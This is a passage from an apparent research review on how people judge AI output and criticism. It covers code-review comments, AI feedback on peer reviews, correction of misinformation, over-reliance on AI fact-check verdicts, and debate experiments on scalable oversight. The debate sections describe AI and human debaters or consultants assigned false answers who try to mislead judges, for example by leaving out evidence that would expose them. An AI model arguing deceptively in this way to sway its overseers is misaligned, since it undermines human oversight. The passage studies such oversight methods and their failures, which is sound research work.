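A comment can also meet one of these definitions while the problem remains. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less but accepts −3. A programmer first reformats the line without changing what it does, then blocks negative numbers but not zero. A third version fixes the problem, but a later edit elsewhere lets zero through again. Alenezi built test histories like this one and tested a rule that treated a comment as resolved once its line had changed. When the problem was still there, the rule marked it as resolved 72.9% of the time. The match with Copilot's resolution rate is a coincidence.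 Alenezi designed the histories to include such failures, so the result doesn't show how often they happen in real projects.

Whether maintainers merged the whole change is even weaker evidence about the comments. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that maintainers merged 45.2% of changes that only AI tools had reviewed and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. They blame noisy AI comments, because in most of the abandoned changes they examined, few comments contained keywords for serious problems. But they didn't count these keywords in merged changes, whose comments may have been just as noisy. The gap may also arise because maintainers spend their own time mainly on changes they expect to accept. And good comments should sometimes stop a bad change from being merged, which lowers the merge rate.

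### A ready-made fix makes a comment more likely to succeed

Cynthia and colleagues used logistic regression to find out which comments developers acted on. This method estimates how each feature of a comment changes the odds that developers act on it, holding the other measured features constant. The odds are the chance that they act on it divided by the chance that they don't. A positive coefficient means that the feature raises the odds, and the odds ratio shows by how much. The researchers excluded comments that only an AI agent had resolved and counted those that developers said they had fixed, even if nobody had marked them as resolved.

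| Feature of the comment | Coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Includes a ready-made code change | 0.481 | 1.62 |
| Cites a rule | 0.134 | 1.14 |
| States a benefit of the change | 0.084 | 1.09 |
| Gives an example | 0.077 | 1.08 |
| Conciseness (per point on a ten-point scale) | 0.057 | 1.06 |
| Relevance (per point) | 0.045 | 1.05 |
| Clarity (per point) | 0.022 | 1.02 |
| Length (logarithm of the number of characters) | −0.077 | 0.93 |
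| Contains any explanation | −0.522 | 0.59 |

Developers acted on 64.6% of comments without a ready-made change (odds of 1.82 to 1). Multiplying those odds by 1.62 for a ready-made change gives 2.95 to 1, or a chance of about 75%. Apart from whether a comment included any explanation, the other features mattered much less. Developers were slightly less likely to act on longer comments, especially those about faults in how the code worked (coefficient −0.156). The researchers did not measure complexity directly, but developers acted on 72% of comments with two kinds of explanation and 65% of those with four or more.

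AI reviewers should still explain their comments, despite the result in the last row. Only 653 comments had no explanation, and most of those were about simple matters like documentation, naming or layout. Developers probably accepted them because they were easy to check and fix.

Together, these features barely help predict whether a developer will act on a comment. Given one comment that was acted on and one that wasn't, the model would rank the first higher 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the comments came from Copilot, and the same features predicted little for Cursor and Codex.

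Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern by looking at changes in the code. Developers addressed 23% of specific AI suggestions when more than about half of the comment was code, but only 4% when it contained none. For human comments, the figures were 90% and 71%. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because developers can easily copy and paste the code. It's also possible that reviewers include code mainly when they have found a definite problem with an obvious solution.

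The recipient's experience also seems to matter. In Sun and colleagues' data, developers with up to 124 earlier contributions to a project addressed 16% of specific AI suggestions, while the most experienced addressed 3%. Experienced developers may write code with fewer real problems, know more about the project's goals or be too confident. The data don't show which of these explains the difference.

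A developer may also reject the proposed fix at first but later accept the criticism. In one case Sun and colleagues describe, an AI reviewer recommended a test to check that a program kept the first and last time points when thinning data. A senior developer objected that thinning drops points and that rounding would make such a strict test fail. The AI agreed about the rounding and proposed a test that allowed a small difference, which the developer adopted. If the tool had been unable to reply, the project might have lost a useful test because the first version was wrong.

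### AI feedback on conference reviews

The studies discussed so far only observed what developers did. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference. They randomly selected about half of the nearly 45,000 peer reviews to receive AI feedback. The AI was the critic, and the human reviewer was both defender and judge, because they alone decided whether to revise their review.

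About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 posted feedback that only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see. The system looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Two models drafted the feedback, a third combined their drafts, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty points, and a fifth formatted the result. Automated tests then blocked feedback that was unconstructive or merely repeated the review.

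Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect because it leaves out 3,521 reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, mostly because they were already good. Even if reviewers revised none of those, the rate for the whole selected group would be 22%, so the feedback clearly caused many revisions.

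A language model estimated that reviewers still used only 12,222 of the 69,836 suggestions, or about 18%. Those who revised their reviews used about two thirds of the suggestions they received and added 80 words on average.

To measure quality, Thakkar and colleagues asked two AI researchers to compare the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. The two researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But the reviews all came from reviewers who had used more than 60% of the suggestions, so they don't represent everybody who received feedback. The pair also judged how clear, specific and useful the reviews were, not whether their criticisms of the papers were correct. The revised reviews were usually longer, and Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier evidence that length biases people who judge reviews.

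The effects on the rest of the process were small. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the AI had sent feedback to their reviewer, and the reviewers' answers were 5.5% longer. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Most of the feedback asked reviewers to be more specific. The AI rarely told them that they had misunderstood a paper, because it could do so only if it was certain and quoted the passage that proved them wrong. When one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of AI models, the AI pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. When another reviewer complained that a paper covered few visual tasks, the AI suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted them into the review word for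 word. Both reviewers count as having used the feedback, but only the first had to check a fact.

### Did people accept the right comments?

As with OpenAI's figures, none of these outcomes shows that a comment was correct. A developer may accept a ready-made change because it looks harmless and takes one click. Zhong and colleagues found that the AI suggestions developers adopted added more lines and slightly more complexity to the code than the human suggestions they adopted. This might mean developers accept unnecessary changes from AI, but useful fixes, such as a check for a missing value, also add lines.

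The same rise in acceptance could therefore be good or bad. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 AI comments are valid and 300 are false alarms. The first row below matches the 64.6% of comments that developers acted on when there was no ready-made change. The other two both match the 75.5% they acted on when there was one.

| | Valid comments accepted (of 700) | False alarms accepted (of 300) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
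|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made change | 560 | 86 | 774 |
| The change helps people recognise valid comments | 669 | 86 | 883 |
| The change makes people less careful | 560 | 195 | 665 |

Compared with the first row, developers make 109 more correct decisions in the second row and 109 fewer in the third. The acceptance rate does not show these differences.

Collecting more data from GitHub would not solve this problem. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that even the direction of a trend in such data can depend on a reasonable choice by the researcher. AI-written changes received independent human review either more or less often than human-written ones, depending on whether the researchers counted the person who had asked the AI for the change as an independent reviewer.

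To test whether ready-made fixes improve decisions, researchers would need comments whose validity they already knew. They could plant bugs in working code, or ask several experts to judge real comments without seeing how developers had responded. The set would have to include convincing false alarms as well as valid comments. The researchers would then randomly choose which developers saw each comment with a ready-made fix and which saw it without one. Otherwise, the comments with fixes might concern easier problems. They could vary the length of a comment in the same way. The ICLR experiment randomised only whether reviewers received feedback, so it can't show which kind of feedback worked best.

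Developers should also say whether they think the problem is real before deciding how to respond. Someone who agrees with a valid comment but writes a different fix would then count as having judged it correctly. Finally, the researchers would need to test the finished code, because a developer can accept a valid comment and still fail to fix the problem.

Two experiments show that parts of this are practical. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomised AI feedback across about 31,000 scientific preprints and tracked later revisions through version histories. Singh and colleagues showed 385 developers correct and incorrect code revisions, randomly varying the code's complexity and whether it was labelled as written by a person or an AI. According to Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, the label had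 no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. So complexity doesn't always make people more cautious, even though developers in Cynthia and colleagues' data acted less often on the longest and most elaborate comments.

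## What helps people give up a wrong AI answer?

A judge can accept a valid criticism and still keep using the wrong answer. The manager in the first section might agree that the supplier grew by 14%, not 41%, correct the report, and still tell the board a week later that the supplier is growing fast. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. People who know that a claim is false still rely on it when reasoning about something else.

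### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert demonstrated the effect in 1994 with a story about a fire. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) repeated their experiment online in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*. Participants read 15 short messages about a warehouse fire and couldn't go back to earlier ones. Message 6 implied that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. One group received no correction. Another group read in message 13 that the closet had been empty, and some participants read this correction followed by evidence of arson. Everyone then answered questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?", and the researchers counted the answers that blamed paint or gas.

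Connor Desai and Reimers ran four versions with 476 participants. In all four, people who had read the correction still blamed paint or gas, even though most participants could recall it. A plain correction clearly reduced these answers in only two versions. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, 65% of participants given a plain correction blamed the paint or gas at least once while also acknowledging the correction. Only 22% relied on the false claim in this way in a similar story about a van crash, so the effect depends heavily on the material. All these participants had been shown the correction, unlike many researchers who cite a retracted paper.

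The questions themselves may cause part of the effect. Someone asked what caused the explosions has to name something, and once the paint and gas are ruled out, the story offers no obvious cause. An alternative explanation, such as arson, is usually expected to help because it supplies the missing cause. People build a mental picture of what happened, and they would rather keep one with a false cause than one with no cause.

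The evidence that corrections work better when they include an alternative explanation is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Connor Desai and Reimers compared plain corrections with ones that included an alternative. When participants typed their own answers, the data favoured no difference by about 3 to 1. When participants divided points among listed causes, the data favoured a difference by about 4 to 1. Each group had only 20 to 25 people.

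A later version also cast doubt on the theory. Some participants never saw message 6 and first heard of the paint and gas when the correction said that the closet had been empty. They blamed paint and gas about as often as people who had read the false claim first, even though they had no false picture to give up. Perhaps people remember "paint and gas" and forget the denial. An alternative could still help in that case by giving them something else to remember.

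Either account gives a critic another reason to supply the right figure as well as pointing out the wrong one.

### How much do corrections change beliefs?

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have measured the effect of corrections in two ways. Comparing people who received a correction with people who heard only the false claim shows how much the correction achieved. Comparing corrected people with people who never heard the claim shows how much of the claim's influence remains.

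*How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) found that corrections had a moderate effect on belief (a correlation of r = .35). *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, false claims still had a very small influence after correction (r = −.05, p = .045).

Chan and Albarracín concluded in 2023 that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were, on average, unsuccessful. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected that this result came from pooling two measures, how much of a false claim's effect a correction removes and how much it leaves. Suppose that a false claim raises average belief from 4 to 8 on a ten-point scale and a correction lowers it to 6, removing two points and leaving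 two. Chan and Albarracín gave the remainder a negative sign before averaging, so a correction that removed half the effect would score zero.

In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended the pooled measure as a test of whether corrections eliminate false beliefs. They pointed out that only 28% of the experiments had reported both comparisons. They also saw signs of publication bias in opposite directions, since researchers who study corrections seemed to leave failures unpublished, while those who study persistence seemed to leave out cases where little persisted. But they agreed that corrections have an effect, and estimated it at d = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50), where d is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations.

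To make these effect sizes easier to compare, the last column below converts each one to the approximate chance that a random person from the first group believes the false claim less than a random person from the second does. A chance of 50% means no difference. The conversion assumes equal groups and bell-shaped distributions.

| Meta-analysis | Groups compared | Effect | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
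| Walter and Murphy | Corrected and uncorrected | r = .35 | 70% |
| Chan and Albarracín (science only) | Corrected and uncorrected | d = 0.39 | 61% |
| Walter and Tukachinsky | Never misinformed and corrected | r = −.05 | 53% |

So corrections usually work, and the warehouse story is unusually hard to correct. But corrections may work less well outside the laboratory. Walter and Murphy found that they had a much smaller effect on real-world misinformation (r = .14) than on claims researchers had made up (r = .48). Corrections that appealed to coherence did best (r = .55), which fits the idea that people want an account that still makes sense.

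Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when people had heard the false claim from a credible source, had heard it several times, or were corrected only after a delay. A long AI report can easily meet all three conditions, because the AI is usually right, a wrong figure can appear in both the summary and the table, and the critic may comment days later.

### Do corrections backfire?

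Experiments have mostly failed to find the "backfire effect" that some researchers had worried about, in which a correction makes people believe the false claim more strongly. If this effect were common, a critic might do better to stay silent about some errors.

One version concerned political loyalty. In 2005 Nyhan and Reifler tried to correct the belief that weapons of mass destruction had turned up in Iraq, and conservatives came to believe it more. When they tried again in 2006, the correction worked. They suggested this was because conservatives had come to care less about the war. *Processing political misinformation* looked for the same effect in two further experiments and did not find it.

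In the other version, a correction backfires because repeating the false claim makes it more familiar. For this reason, writers of guides for journalists and teachers advised against repeating myths. But according to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, the only clear demonstration was in an unpublished manuscript about a flyer on flu vaccination. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) failed to replicate a similar published result. Its design gave the effect a good chance to appear, since one group saw only a bare list of myths, and the researchers tested people again after a week.

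A critic can therefore safely quote the wrong answer to a judge who has already read it. Connor Desai and Reimers cite a study in which corrections that repeated the false claim worked better than those that avoided it. A critic has slightly more reason for care when the judge hasn't seen the error, because participants who read about the paint and gas only in a correction still mentioned them later.

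These experiments don't test how people respond to false corrections. In the warehouse story, the correction is always true, so every participant who accepts it has improved. But a critic's comment on an AI output may be a false alarm, and wording that makes true corrections more effective may also make false ones more effective. Experiments on AI answers can measure both effects by including right and wrong answers and counting what people gain and lose on each.

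### When people know that the AI is usually right

Two tendencies could make a judge stick to a wrong AI answer. Automation bias is assuming that a machine's answer is right and paying too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is favouring information that fits what one already believes, wherever that belief came from. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

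Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested two ways to help people judge an AI that they knew was usually right. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose these topics so that few participants would already know the answers. Participants gave a first guess, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants also read two AI-written arguments before the conversation, one for each answer.

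Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always copying its direct answer. They were right in only 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where that answer was wrong, compared with about 82% of cases where it was right. Participants who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, but did not improve significantly more from first guess to final answer. Their stated probabilities were also further from the truth on average, because the model was right three times out of four and trusting it usually helped.

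The benefit on wrong answers came from an analysis that Recchia and colleagues had not planned in advance, so it needs a replication. Their reading of the 72 successes also shows that they were fragile. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 switched to the right answer and argued for it. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself often, and a stronger model that repeats the same mistake consistently would give people fewer such clues.

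People in the second study had much more time and could use the internet. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer and explanation, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. The freelancers who received the list scored 73% and the others 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the listed questions would help a non-expert, so the study tested mediocre guidance.

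Doing their own research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even though later participants could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias. They think people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. For example, a Lojban translation might get "at the funeral" right but the verb wrong.

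Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 may have made mistakes on questions where the easily found web pages were misleading, so people would have gone wrong even without seeing its answer. Ten other freelancers researched the questions without AI help and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, but two others scored 50% and 58%. The equal averages could hide a gain from seeing right answers and a loss from seeing wrong ones. This comparison can't settle the question, because the group had only ten people and they weren't randomly assigned.

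Both models date from 2023. AI answers are now right more often, so deferring to them is more sensible on average, and people get less practice at catching errors. More accurate models also affect how to read an earlier, more hopeful study by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a model beat both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data on factual questions and found that people did worse after longer conversations. The participants may have succeeded largely by answering what they already knew and copying the model on the rest, a strategy that stops working once the model can answer everything they can.

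### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a form of help that made people more accurate on hard cases (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). People judged whether single sentences written by Google's chatbot, then called Bard, were accurate. The study used 1,918 sentences from late 2023 and early 2024, each labelled by a vote of three trained fact-checkers.

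The researchers built an AI checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict among the properly formatted results. They used the share of results that agreed with this verdict as the checker's confidence.

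The AI checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while people hired online and working alone averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the checker was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Letting people decide those 280 sentences and the checker decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried to help people with those 280 sentences. They divided new raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the checker's output. The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters in five of the groups, separately for sentences the checker got right and sentences it got wrong.

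| What raters saw | Verdict right | Verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The above with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Full arguments for both verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

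The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. Jain and colleagues also give the unaided accuracy as 69.3% in a chart caption, but 67.3% fits their breakdown by right and wrong verdicts. Quotations therefore raised accuracy by about six percentage points, or four if the caption is correct.

The "verdict wrong" column shows over-reliance. People working alone judged 61.5% of these sentences correctly, but those shown the AI's reasoning and verdict judged only about 45% correctly, so seeing the AI's output led to roughly a quarter fewer correct judgements. Under-reliance appears in the "verdict right" column, where people were still wrong 14% of the time even after seeing a correct verdict and the reasons for it.

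The checker was right about 169 of the 280 sentences and wrong about 111. Adding its reasoning and verdict led an average rater to judge about 25 more sentences correctly where the checker was right, but about 18 fewer where it was wrong. Quotations alone led to about 14 more correct judgments where the checker was right and no fewer where it was wrong. Jain and colleagues also count the quotation group's remaining errors as under-reliance, which stretches the term because these raters never saw the checker's verdict.

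Quotations probably worked because they are useful even when the checker reached the wrong conclusion. If the checker found the right passage but misread it, a rater who sees only the passage can still read it correctly. Raters took longest with search results that had no selected quotations, and those results didn't clearly help, so the selection seems to matter.

One-turn debate neither helped nor hurt compared with working alone. Raters saw one full argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate, which was twice as much text as any other group saw. Some may have ignored it because of its length, or because nobody had trained the model to argue both sides. Recchia and colleagues found that arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but their comparison group had also talked to the model, so the two results need not conflict. Compared with DeepMind's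 raters who saw one argument and a verdict, the debate group likewise did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right. An opposing argument seems to offset much of the first one's influence. Debates in which the sides answer each other might have a larger effect.

Would a verdict be worth showing if the AI were right more often? Suppose it is right on a share q of the sentences, and raters keep the accuracy in the table for right and wrong verdicts. Their expected accuracy in per cent is:

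quotations only: 79.3q + 64(1 − q)

quotations, reasoning and verdict: 86q + 45(1 − q)

The full display becomes better once q passes about 74%, but above about 76%, the AI's verdict alone is more accurate than either group of raters. Showing people the verdict therefore gives the most accurate result only in this narrow range. Raters would do better on easier sentences, which would move these thresholds, but the calculation shows why it made sense to give people only the cases where the AI was unsure and to withhold its opinion.

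The evidence that quotations help is weaker than the evidence that verdicts do harm. Of the nine kinds of help, only quotations had a significant overall benefit (p = .023), and if none of the nine worked, there would still be a roughly 19% chance of at least one looking this good. Over-reliance on the reasoning and verdict was much clearer (p < .001), and it appeared again when raters could double their hourly pay by judging at least 80% of sentences correctly.

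The results changed when Jain and colleagues later repeated parts of the experiment with people from the same pool, many of whom had improved with practice. Those working alone now scored 74.1% on the 280 hard sentences. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, perhaps because these raters had learned to find good sources themselves. The full display with the AI's confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

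This complicates the paper's best result, 91.3% overall accuracy when the AI decided the confident cases and people shown quotations voted on the rest. People who had taken part before could join that vote, while the 89.3% without quotations came from the first round. In the later experiments, the same procedure reached 90.3% without quotations and 90.5% with them. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from practice.

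### What to show, and when

For the manager, the closest equivalent to the display that worked would show the report's sentence about 41% growth beside the line from page 12 of the accounts, with a link and no verdict. Jain and colleagues tested that kind of display on single sentences with inexperienced raters. We can only infer that it would work for a long report, where the manager has to judge an argument as well as a fact, or for an AI critic's comments, which nearly always contain a verdict. A critic could still show the quotation first and hide its conclusion behind a button.

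None of these experiments showed people the evidence first and the AI's verdict afterwards. Jain and colleagues left the verdict out entirely. Showing it late might help people who had misread the evidence, or it might bring back the over-reliance. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to decide before seeing it. Yet all of Recchia and colleagues' participants stated a probability before they saw the AI's answer, and they still moved strongly towards it. Their first answers were little better than chance, so they had no reason to defend them. Asking people to decide after they have read the evidence but before they see the verdict would probably work better.

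Often it is too late to hide the AI's answer, because the manager has already read the report. A judge who hasn't seen the answer may still guess it, for instance if the question is whether the AI itself is safe, and Recchia and colleagues warn that this guess alone could bias the judge. Their first study gives some support for showing the judge the best case for the other answer before the judge discusses the question with the AI. This should help most when the AI is often wrong. When the AI is nearly always right, it could lead judges to give up more correct answers than wrong ones, and the critic would do better to use it only in doubtful cases.

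The exact wording of a criticism probably matters less than its content. In *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) compared formats in four experiments and found that none had a large advantage as long as the correction contained the essential information. The critic's reputation may matter more. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* reports that people believed a correction more when its source seemed expert and honest. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim. By analogy, the AI that wrote "41%" could check the accounts and withdraw the figure itself. None of these studies tested this with AI answers, and it would do harm if the AI also withdrew true figures whenever a critic objected.

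A correction may also need repeating. In the second experiment of *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, the correction accounted for 49% of the variation in how much people relied on a false claim when researchers asked immediately (after allowing for whether people had heard the claim before), but only 7% after a delay. The manager who accepts 14% today may have 41% in mind again when the contract comes up for renewal. Software could replace the wrong figure in every document that copied it and show the correction again when somebody opens one of them. This suggestion is also an inference, but the approach relies less on people's memory than a single comment does.

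## Does debate help human judges recognise valid criticism?

Google DeepMind's raters gained nothing from one-turn debate, but in that format neither side replied to the other, and the case for debate rests largely on the replies. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) based their proposal in *AI safety via debate* on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They wrote that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question.

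They illustrate the claim with a photo of a cat that only the debaters can see. The honest debater points to the cat's green eye. The liar, who has to defend "dog", says that the green spot is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that if it were grass, there would also be green above or below the spot. Each lie needs another lie to support it, until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the honest debater can show to the judge.

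### One debate, turn by turn

In the basic version of debate, both AI systems answer a question and then argue. The judge decides which one said the most useful true things, and that system wins while the other loses.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge prefers it. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that express passport service takes only two weeks, and the judge goes back to Bali. If Alice can't find a flaw in that reply, Bob wins.

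A judge who stopped after the passport objection would have chosen wrongly, so the debate should continue until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Alice can't win by switching to Hawaii, because Bob only had to show that Alaska wasn't the best answer. This rule keeps debates short because the judge follows one chain of objections instead of comparing every advantage of every destination.

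The same method can settle questions too big for the judge to check directly. Suppose Alice says there are 175 prime numbers up to 1,024, when there are 172. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. The true figures are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob picks a half that she counted wrongly, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way. After ten divisions they disagree about one number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Doubling the range adds one more division.

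This works only if Bob can find the wrong half and the judge can check the last number. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody can show the judge the coin.

In their proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Most experiments instead assign one debater a false answer, which shows how often the false answer wins but not whether AI systems trained through debate would choose to lie.

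### Debates about a story the judge can't read

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested 194 online workers on two-choice questions about long stories, mostly science fiction, giving them 90 seconds to look at each story. Some workers also saw quotations chosen by writers who knew the story, and others saw the quotations with an argument for each answer. The quotations made people more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

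The researchers suspected that the arguments had failed because neither side responded to the other. They added rebuttals in a follow-up, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues' *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges who could look at the story for up to five minutes answered 74.8% of questions correctly when they saw only quotations and 72.2% when they also saw arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could be due to chance.

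Debate did better when the judges couldn't see the story at all. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions from the same collection, and most of its debaters came from New York University's debate team. Judges read only the debaters' statements and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. They chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies (p = .04), in which one person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

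In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then replaced the human debaters with AI systems. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. Judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters.

Debate does better in these experiments when the story is hidden from judges, partly because they then have no other source of evidence. Parrish and colleagues' judges had the story and the quotations whether or not they saw arguments, so their experiments measured only what the arguments added. Khan and colleagues' unaided judges had no evidence, so the rise from 60% to 88% includes the value of seeing the quotations.

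The comparison with consultancy is fairer, because a consultant can quote the story too. A consultant defending the wrong answer can leave out the passage that would expose it, whereas an opposing debater has good reason to quote it. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy to the judge failing to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. They also suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it. This could explain why judges did better in debates even though consultants quoted more of the story per round.

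When Khan and colleagues removed the quotation system, AI judges became less accurate. The AI judges did best with quotations and no arguments, much like the people in DeepMind's experiment. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right.

Debate also helps less when the debater arguing for the wrong answer is unconvincing. Michael and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4 as the debater and consultant, and judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. When GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, judges still chose the right one 87% of the time, compared with 60% when the consultant was human.

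Some mistakes in the human debates look avoidable. In the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence 46% of the time, and the judge stopped after one round 25% of the time. These percentages come from only about 25 debates, but requiring a second round would be an easy precaution.

### When judges already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues' judges had almost no opinion before the debate because they knew nothing about the story, whereas people who judge criticism usually start with an opinion. Carro and colleagues therefore studied 507 people in five experiments on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and neither had a text that the judge couldn't see.

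Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not developed supersonic aircraft. The researchers used these answers to group participants by whether their general belief was correct or mistaken. Where one group was too large, a program randomly removed some of its responses. The final groups in the main debate experiment had 47 people with the correct belief and 45 with the mistaken one. The consultancy groups were less balanced, with 48 and 32 people respectively.

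Next, participants chose between two more specific statements and said how confident they were. One pair was about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, restricting an existing market. The false one was that it had funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. In the debate, one side cited Concorde's passenger service, and the other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. After three rounds, participants chose again.

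Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, or from 38 to 53 of the 92 people (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, or from 41 to 39 of 80 people. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate.

A score of 57.6% is still modest, because guessing between two choices would get 50% on average. With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, so the final score alone can't rule out guessing. The judges also started almost nine points below 50%, so accuracy would have risen by that much if debate had merely made them all forget their first answer and guess.

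However, people were more likely to change their answer after a debate if it was wrong. Of the 54 who started with the wrong statement, 19 switched to the right one, while only four of the 38 who started with the right statement abandoned it. In consultancy, people with right and wrong first answers switched at about the same rate, as one would expect if they were following a consultant who was wrong half the time.

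People with mistaken general beliefs improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, and those with correct beliefs from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant on its own. The first group had more room to improve, and most of its members still chose the false statement after the debate.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people applied what they had learned to a related question. After the debate about American policy, for instance, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the related question afterwards, which was not significantly better than chance.

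The researchers wrote the statements, and no subject experts checked them. In the example above, the "false" statement is partly accurate, because the American government funded the development of a supersonic airliner until 1971. If other items have similar problems, some judges who were marked wrong may have had good reasons for their choice.

Judges' confidence after the debate was a useful but imperfect guide to whether they were right. Carro and colleagues pooled the 92 people with others who had judged a debate before discussing it in groups. Overall, 61.3% were right, compared with 74% of those with confidence of at least 75 and 75% of those with confidence of at least 85. Those with confidence of at least 85 made only 27.6% of the judgements. Confidence was much more informative in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where the judges were trained and the quotations verified. There, keeping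 only judgements with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

### Do several judges do better than one?

Irving and colleagues had worried that judges might cling to false beliefs whatever the debaters said, and suggested taking a majority vote of several judges. If each of three independent judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability:

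3p² − 2p³

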